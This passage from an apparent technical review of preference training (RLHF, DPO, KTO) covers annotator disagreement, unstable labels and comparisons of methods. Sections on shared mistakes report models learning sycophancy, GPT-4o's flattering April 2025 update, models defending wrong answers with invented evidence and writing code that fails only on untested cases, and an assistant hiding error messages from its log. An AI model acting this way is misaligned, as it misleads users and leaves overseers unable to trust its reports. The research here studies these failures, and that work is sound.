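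| B | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 77% |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 43% |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 10% |

Suppose that, of four answers, A has the highest average rating and wins 70% of its comparisons with each of B, C and D. B usually loses to A but always beats C and D, so it wins more often overall. The reward model therefore gives B the highest reward, even though the majority in every pair prefers the answer with the higher average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. Without C and D, A would have come first, so the result depends on which other answers the developer included.

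The same table shows how annotators could manipulate the outcome. Suppose the three annotators actually consider A the second-best answer. If they voted honestly, A would win 90% of its comparisons and B 77%. By voting as if A were the worst, they put B first. The Borda count is well known to reward this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference training has the same problem.

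Real datasets rarely draw pairs uniformly. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew pairs mostly from a model's own predictions in a simulated robot task, and the best-fitting order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. One truthful judge made all the comparisons, so the study doesn't involve disagreement between people, but it shows that the Borda count only approximates the best-fitting order when some responses are compared more often than others.

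Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That condition is plausible for careless mistakes, but much less so when one group strongly dislikes a particular kind of answer. They also prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to determine which response has the higher average utility, so no other way of processing the comparisons would solve the problem completely.

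### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(κ(u(A) − u(B)))

The number κ describes how reliably users choose what they value more, and is unrelated to the beta in RLHF. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility that was achievable.

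Votes lose information about strong preferences because the logistic curve flattens. With κ at 5, a user whose utilities for the two responses differ by 0.2 chooses the better one 73% of the time, and a user whose utilities differ by 1 chooses it 99% of the time. The second preference is five times as strong, but it moves the expected vote only about twice as far from an even split. If the chance of a vote rose linearly with the difference in utility, adding up votes would add up utilities, and this loss would disappear.

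Every method therefore has a distortion of at least about κ/2 when each user makes only one comparison, even with unlimited users. With κ at 5, the exact bound is 2.5. Without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF is at least roughly κ when κ is large, and grows no faster than κ². With a limit, it can grow exponentially with κ. It can even be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, as when a developer always pairs a strong model's response with a weak one's. A policy under a KL limit often must spread its probability over several responses, so errors in the sizes of the rewards matter as well as errors in their order. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

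Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, keeps its distortion near κ/2 with or without the limit. This is a stronger argument for it than its ability to handle cycles. But distortion describes the worst case, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much utility real users lose with existing models. The analysis also treats each prompt separately and assumes the policy can represent any distribution over responses.

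### Why comparisons can't reveal types of annotator

A developer who knew that annotators fell into two groups could train for each group. However, Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying the types of annotator behind a dataset requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each pair splits evenly, and B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. Now suppose half rank the answers B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. Each pair still splits evenly, but the compromise is A. If each annotator compares only one pair, the datasets from these two populations look the same. A full ranking from each annotator would distinguish them.

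InstructGPT's rankings contained some of this information, but its reward model used them only as sets of pairs. Many datasets also leave out which annotator made which choice. Gölz and colleagues note that if the data doesn't identify users and each may make only one comparison, it is impossible to group them and estimate a reward for each group.

### How often annotators disagree

The MultiPref dataset is one of the few that keep individual annotators' choices. It contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. This figure includes both opposite choices and cases in which only one expert declared a tie, so it doesn't show how often the experts picked opposite winners.

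Jha also compared the two groups, using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, so that he didn't have to break ties within a group. The groups still gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs are probably easier than the rest, so the rate of opposite choices across all pairs may be higher. On MT-Bench, another dataset, the benchmark's authors and outside experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

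The groups disagreed about as often when the two models in a pair were close in quality as when they were far apart, so a developer can't remove the disagreement just by dropping pairs from models of similar quality.

Averages hid most of these differences. Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order. But Jha estimates that switching groups would change at least one model's position in 28% of six-model rankings and 86% of ten-model rankings. He suspects that training reward models is riskier than ranking models, because training uses the label on each pair, but he didn't test this. He also tried three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Replacing people with a model can therefore favour one group's judgements without anyone choosing to do so.

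Jha's figures come from two people per group. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 annotations per item on responses to 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor about time. Annotators rated 750 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs. Their choices often split widely, and on some pairs every option had nearly equal support.

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four language-model judges. The correlations were substantially lower on responses that divided the annotators and on responses that people rated about equally. They attribute this to training on examples where people mostly agree. Part of the drop may be statistical, because responses with a wide spread of ratings tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and correlations fall when the averages vary less, even if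 the model's errors are no larger. Still, a reward model's preference for one of these responses over another has the least support from people, and training can turn that preference into a strong tendency in the language model.

These studies measure disagreement but don't fully explain it. Some of it arises because annotators have no stable preference, and two annotators can also differ because one misread the response.

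### Rewards that represent disagreement

One remedy is to give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version has the reward model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a number. A vote share of 0.7 requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.52. The means could be 0.52 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 5.2 apart with a combined spread of 10. The ten votes on the sleep question can't distinguish these cases, so the reward model has to learn the spread from other comparisons.

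The researchers tested this on Anthropic's conversation data, in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward models' training data didn't indicate which criterion applied to each pair. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into helping with something dangerous. For a version that predicted a distribution over fixed score levels, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers used its average score. It fell to 13.4% when they instead scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With that scoring, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

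The improvement therefore came from caution about responses with a wide spread of scores. The researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing responses and didn't train a policy. Caution also favors some annotators over others. In the table of four answers, a cautious method would choose B, which nobody rates below 3, over A, which seven people rate 10 and three rate 0. This protects the minority but gives the majority an answer they like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

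Another version predicts the vote share directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language-model judges to output the probability that a random annotator would prefer response A to response B. The judge's reward is 1 − (q − y)², where q is that probability and y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. When 70% of annotators prefer A, the average reward is 0.79 for q = 0.7 and 0.7 for q = 1. The average reward is highest when q matches the true vote share, even if training includes only one vote per pair.

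With the same number of annotations, training on 50,000 prompts with one vote each worked better than training on 5,000 prompts with ten. The best Gemma-2-9B judge had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the best untrained method and 0.084 for a simple correction of the model's confidence. Its predictions were still typically off by about 28 percentage points. The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing different personas, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts disagreement between people. A developer who knows the vote share must still decide what the policy should do with it.

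### Mixtures and separate models

Mixture methods assume that annotators fall into a few types, and estimate those types during training. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO that uses expectation-maximisation, the algorithm that Cai and Li used to estimate users' attentiveness. Such a method generally estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, trains a policy for each type on annotations weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. It needs rankings or several linked choices from each annotator, for the reason given above.

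If the developer already knows the groups, it can train a separate model for each one, or even for each person. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* for four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained their answers. They trained a small set of extra parameters for each annotator, first with SFT on that person's annotations and then with DPO. In the DPO step, the target annotator's response was preferred and another annotator's response to the same item was rejected. The rejected response was less typical of the target annotator, not wrong. Adding DPO imitated individual annotators better than SFT alone.

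The study also provides good evidence that people differ in stable ways. In one dataset, a classifier given a single annotation identified which of the four annotators had written it 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations, it was right 96% of the time. But these were language-analysis tasks with written explanations, and the classifier may have relied largely on writing style, so preferences between chatbot responses could be less consistent.

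Training a separate model for each group requires enough data from each. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO could help, because approvals and disapprovals are cheap enough to collect from groups that existing datasets under-represent. Sometimes it is simpler to put the hidden context into the prompt. If users say they have insomnia or want a one-line answer, the reward model can learn different preferences for different requests, and one policy can serve both groups.

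### The case for one averaged model

Dividing a dataset of 10,000 comparisons evenly among ten groups would leave each with only 1,000, about half of what reward models needed to do much better than chance in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Annotators also share many of their preferences, as InstructGPT's test on annotators left out of training suggested. For qualities such as clarity, pooling everyone's judgements gives a better estimate than any one group could.

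Separate models also require the developer to decide which group a user belongs to, and a wrong guess based on age or nationality could serve the user worse than a single model that averages everyone's preferences. Some disagreements shouldn't lead to different answers. If 30% of annotators prefer a response with a false claim about sleeping pills, giving them that response would not serve them well.

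The averaged model is hardest to defend when the same people are always in the minority. When ten annotators split seven to three on every prompt, everyone gets their preferred answer most of the time if the minority changes at random, but if it is always the same three people, the model suits the other seven and consistently fails those three. The vote shares are identical in both cases, so a developer can tell which is happening only if the dataset records who made each choice. Jha had to exclude two other well-known datasets because one had a single annotator per conversation and the other published only combined scores. Keeping individual choices takes few extra resources, and a developer can always average them later.

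## When annotations are unstable or mistaken

The ten annotators who split seven to three over the sleep question may all have had firm views, some may have had no preference and picked at random, or the seven may have shared a mistake. Collecting more votes averages out random choices but makes a shared mistake look more certain.

### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same thing happens when people judge language models. They divide annotations into four kinds. Each example in the table comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses,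 and shows scores out of 100 that one person gave the same response on different occasions.

| Kind | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
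| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the response or the task | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

A constructed preference can still be useful. An annotator who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. They also accept that annotators often have stable preferences when one response is clearly good and the other is clearly bad.

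A developer can test an annotator's consistency in four ways. The developer can show the annotator the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of two responses, or compare the annotator's judgements of different items that raise the same issue. For the first three, the score is the fraction of items on which the two answers match. On a 100-point scale, answers within 15 points of each other can count as a match.

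Passing these tests doesn't prove that an annotation measures what the developer intended. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their meaning consistently. Interviewing annotators is a better way to find this problem.

Annotators who choose at random make the other annotators' preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a third of annotators choose at random and 80% of the rest prefer A. A's expected share of the votes is (1/3 × 0.5) + (2/3 × 0.8), or 0.7. RLHF and DPO would fit a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to this vote, although the gap among people who have a preference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Asking everyone the same question again would reveal the random choices. If the people with a preference always repeated their answers, about 83% of all answers would match the first round, because those who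 choose at random would repeat theirs only half the time.

### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analyse comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). The same 100 people rated each of its 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They rated the prompts rather than a model's responses, so the ratings aren't preference annotations in the usual sense.

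Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure probably overstates instability. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those 65 had responses from the same model. People may have had good reasons to score the others differently.

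The remaining 44 cases are better evidence, with an average difference of 35 points. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied partly on the content, treating large swings on greetings as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them. They examined only inconsistent cases, so they can't say what share of all annotations are non-attitudes.

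PluriHarms identifies three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings of those two prompts also differed, at about 80 and 65, so annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers missed.

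The paper's main results use another measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

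The random sets contained as many ratings as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts within the theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means grouping by theme made no difference.

People below the median ratio, the more consistent group, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. If the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by half that gap, or 6.6 points. According to the paper, however, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by the full 13.2 points.

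Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering annotators by consistency flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure may count both, since they add up to 28 verdicts, or 18.7%.

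Even the lower figure may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle of their harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can change the majority.

### Whether filtering removes sincere minorities

The inconsistency ratio may not measure instability. An annotator might rate a question about protecting personal data 5, a borderline question about privacy 50 and a request to steal someone's records 95. These ratings could vary as much as the annotator's ratings across all themes, giving a ratio near 1, even if the annotator would give the same ratings a week later. Someone who rated all three prompts around 90 would appear more consistent.

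Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who pay attention to detail and keep people who react to the subject. It would also make the labels stricter by removing people with high ratios, who see less harm in the prompts and may be sincere in that view. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, although annotators' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation.

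Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so filtering out people with high ratios would probably not single out a demographic group. But it could still remove a minority who share an opinion. The ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with a person's average harm rating, so filtering would mostly remove people with more permissive opinions.

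Testing annotators with repeated items is fairer to those with minority views, because someone who gives the same unpopular answer twice passes the test. It still penalises people with weak preferences. A person who chooses A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Ghafouri and colleagues suggest reviewing flagged annotators before excluding anyone, and mention giving their annotations less weight as an alternative. It is not yet known whether either step improves a reward model.

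A developer can also prevent some unstable answers. The researchers recommend leaving greetings out of preference data, offering an "unsure" option, and asking about qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately.

### How the methods handle unstable choices

Ghafouri and colleagues trained no models, so the effects on each method have to be inferred from how it uses the annotations.

In RLHF, the reward model learns from many similar pairs, so random choices partly cancel out, but they still narrow the reward gaps. In the example where a third of annotators pick at random, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising beta by about 60% for that pair. Before training the policy, a developer can test the reward model on new pairs to check whether it has memorised random choices.

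DPO is more vulnerable to unstable or mistaken annotations when each pair has only one vote. It can fit a random choice as if every annotator agreed with it, and this error directly distorts the policy.

KTO can tolerate many random labels, but labels for single responses are also unstable because an annotator may be stricter on one day than on another. This matters less when the annotator compares two responses. In PRISM, the same annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10 and 100. With a cut-off of 50, the reply would be labelled undesirable in one case and desirable in the other.

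If a language model writes the revisions, CLAIR avoids unstable human choices. But when the original answer needed no improvement, the preference for the revision is close to a non-attitude, meaning a response given without a real opinion behind it.

### How a shared mistake becomes a goal

Annotators can also have a stable preference for the wrong response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when a user states a false belief and annotators tend to favour responses that agree with it.

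Suppose a user says that whisky before bed will cure their insomnia. The reference model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If annotators prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing responses have one reward and all correcting responses have another, the best policy with beta at 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This modest bias in the annotations therefore raises the model's rate of agreement from 20% to about 94%.

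The outcome also depends on the reference model. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same training would have raised that rate to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

Rewards vary among real responses, and a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 2. Corrections score higher on average, and training with beta at 1 makes agreement less common. With beta at 0.25, the few agreeing responses with a reward of 2 gain so much probability that agreement becomes more common. A developer who tested only light training, with beta at 1, could miss the problem.

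Shapira and colleagues also work out which annotations create the reward gap. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap depends on the average log-odds of preferring agreement, across pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting response. Suppose annotators compare an agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer it to nine of the corrections 55% of the time, but to the tenth, which is unusually clear, only 5% of the time. The average log-odds is about −0.11, so corrections get a higher reward on average, even though annotators prefer agreement more often than not in nine of the ten comparisons. Including some very good corrections in the data could therefore help shift the reward towards correction.

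One study tested whether real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge to the correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

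This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap predicts the change in behaviour. It doesn't show that annotators caused the gap, because the researchers didn't trace the reward models' scores back to individual annotations. But they cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

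Annotators may favour responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Lambert raises the same issue and points out that a conversation can't continue in real time if someone else has to judge each response.

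One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the whisky example, a penalty of 0.41 would return agreement to 20%, the reference model's rate, but would not remove the sycophancy that model already had. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a response only implies it.

### Length bias

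Length can become a goal in the same way. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the extra length adds about 0.41 to the reward. Making an answer longer is usually easier than making it better, so training may raise the reward by adding text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a case in which a reward model was trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The language model trained against it wrote long, lower-quality responses.

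A preference for longer answers can be correct when the extra length adds useful detail. To test whether annotators are rewarding length itself, a developer can pad a short answer with repetition and ask them to compare the two versions. If they choose the padded version more than half the time, they are rewarding length. Lambert notes that length and formatting biases are easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy, which often reflects human tendencies that written instructions don't cover.

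### Mistakes that annotators can't see

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

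For the questions, the study used two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programs, so the study rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests. This stood in for evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

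After RLHF, people approved the models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model. For programs, the increase was 18.3 points. With the same reward model, people's overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

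The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle reasoning errors. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and failed only in cases evaluators didn't test. Nobody had rewarded them for misleading people as such. The models were small and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But the experiment is strong evidence that human approval can rise without a matching improvement in the work.

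Sometimes annotators can't detect a mistake because they see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from its log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. When the log shows no error, the annotator thinks there is an 80% chance of success and values the result at 8. The annotator therefore values a failed installation at 8 if the error message is hidden and at 0 if it is visible, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide the message.

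Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes its results look better than they are. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy gives up some real value to make a better impression. For example, a successful installation with a quiet log has a true value of 10 but appears to be worth only 8. If the assistant fills the log with details that prove success, and the clutter lowers the true value to 9 but raises the apparent value to 9, training favours the cluttered log. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that is best under RLHF but not truly best must show at least one of these problems.

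A developer could reduce these problems by showing annotators more of what happened or by modeling what they believe about the part they can't see. Lang and colleagues find that modeling these beliefs can recover the true value of each outcome in some cases, but in others many different values fit the annotations equally well.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

When users supply the annotations, a model can become sycophantic, as an update to ChatGPT showed. OpenAI released the update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

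OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach its models to apply its behavioural principles. In this update, OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

According to OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse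 in some cases.

A small change in the balance between signals can be enough. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. (OpenAI didn't publish its weights, and these are invented.)

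The tests before release mostly missed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. If users approve of flattery, it will look like an improvement in both training and the trial.

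OpenAI later said that behavioural problems should block a release and that it would add tests for sycophancy. Its explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the user signal, so its accounts don't show how much that signal contributed.

### How the methods handle shared mistakes

All four methods can learn a consistent error, but in different ways. RLHF is especially vulnerable to errors that the policy can exploit with new responses, because the policy keeps generating responses until it finds ones that score well, as in over-optimisation. However, RLHF also lets a developer examine the reward model, add a penalty or combine the model's scores with other signals before training the policy.

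Ordinary DPO doesn't generate new responses during training, so the model has fewer chances to learn better ways to mislead annotators. But repeatedly collecting annotations on the latest policy's responses would bring those chances back. DPO also has no separate reward that a developer can correct, so the simplest remedy is to change the preference pairs.

KTO is well suited to learning from users' approvals, so it can easily learn their mistakes too. OpenAI trained GPT-4o using reinforcement learning with several rewards, so that case isn't a test of KTO, but KTO could use the same ratings directly. Suppose 60% of users approve of a frank answer and 80% approve of a flattering one. If approvals and disapprovals have equal weight and both answers are the same distance from the reference point, KTO makes both more likely but pushes the flattering one up three times as hard. Users who see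 only one response may never learn that a franker one was available. Once the model favours flattery strongly enough, disapprovals of flattering answers contradict its learned preference, and KTO gives them less weight.

CLAIR replaces human annotators' mistakes with the reviser's. A reviser that tends to reassure people, for example, could put the same error into every pair.

### Checks for each fault

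No single check finds both unstable and mistaken annotations.

| Check | What a bad result suggests | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same item again | The annotator has no settled preference or wasn't paying attention | Mistakes that the annotator repeats |
| Swap the order of the responses | The choice depends on position | Mistakes about content |
| Compare responses of equal length | Length explained many of the earlier choices | Other biases, such as a taste for flattery |
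| Have experts judge a sample again | Annotators share an error or can't see one | Errors that the experts share |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. The results for individuals are still rough, since with 20 repeats, someone who truly agrees with their own earlier answers 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90%.

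Repeating a comparison with the two responses swapped can reveal a position bias that repeating it in the same order would miss. An annotator who always picks the first response will seem perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will reverse every choice when it changes. An annotator who picks at random will choose the same response as before about half the time in both cases.

To test whether a reward model relies on length, a developer can compare its accuracy on all pairs with its accuracy on pairs of similar length. If the model predicts 72% of choices overall but only 58% when the lengths are similar, much of what it learned was probably length. In DPO or KTO, the developer can run the same test with the implicit rewards.

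These checks are especially important when the annotator is a language model. A model can give the same answer every time and still favour long responses or whichever response comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues note that both biases are well documented in model judges, and warn that a judge's agreement with human annotations is poor evidence of its quality if those annotations were unreliable. For CLAIR, a blind comparison of revisions with originals can reveal such biases only if the judges don't share them.

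Experts need more time and information than the original annotators had. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the correct answers about the passages came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. For an assistant that uses software, an expert would need the full record of its actions, including any errors missing from the log the user saw.

The sample should also include pairs on which the annotators agreed, because they may all have made the same mistake. But an annotator who disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily mistaken, since experts often disagree with each other and some differences reflect values. The results are clearest for questions with verifiable answers, such as whether a program works or whether whisky cures insomnia.

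## Choosing a method: comparisons, current practice and a decision procedure

DPO, KTO and CLAIR each performed well in the paper that introduced it. Other groups have since compared most of these methods on the same models and data, but disagree about which is best.

### DPO and PPO in 2024

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained TÜLU 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with RLHF using PPO. They scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness.

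The choice of data mattered much more. When Ivison and colleagues trained the model with DPO on a wider range of datasets, its average score varied from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Training on the worst dataset, which contained votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the visitors preferred more toxic responses. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53 to 58, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

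Xu, Fu and colleagues studied the same question that year in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites their work as evidence that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if developers tune it carefully and use on-policy data.

### Comparisons that include KTO

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in more than 3,500 training runs, using human preferences between summaries and between chatbot responses. Each algorithm had the same computing budget, enough to try three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. A larger Gemma model then compared the trained models' responses to 200 prompts with the original model's.

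Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers, and Li used the same learning rate for every method instead of tuning it for each one.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether preferences learned in one domain carry over to another. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had the models summarise both Reddit posts and news articles. They used GPT-5-nano to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. In a separate safety test, they trained the models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence.

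The table gives percentages, which are comparable only within a row.

| Test | DPO | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues: summaries, wins over the SFT model | 69 | 57 | 58 |
| Spangher and colleagues: dialogue, wins over the SFT model | 69 | 59 | 59 |
| Li: school mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1 | 51.2 | – |
| Li: school mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 83.9 | 80.2 | – |
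| Karouzos and colleagues: Reddit summaries, Llama | 89.9 | 81.1 | 44.3 |
| Karouzos and colleagues: news summaries, Llama | 58.1 | 51.1 | 59.7 |
| Karouzos and colleagues: safe responses about violence, OLMo without SFT | 58.1 | 76.5 | – |

DPO beats KTO in five of the seven rows, which is some evidence for trying DPO first when the data consists of pairs. The comparison is only weak evidence of how well KTO works with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because Li and Karouzos and colleagues made KTO's labels by splitting pairs. None of these studies tested CLAIR's revisions.

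### Why the rankings change

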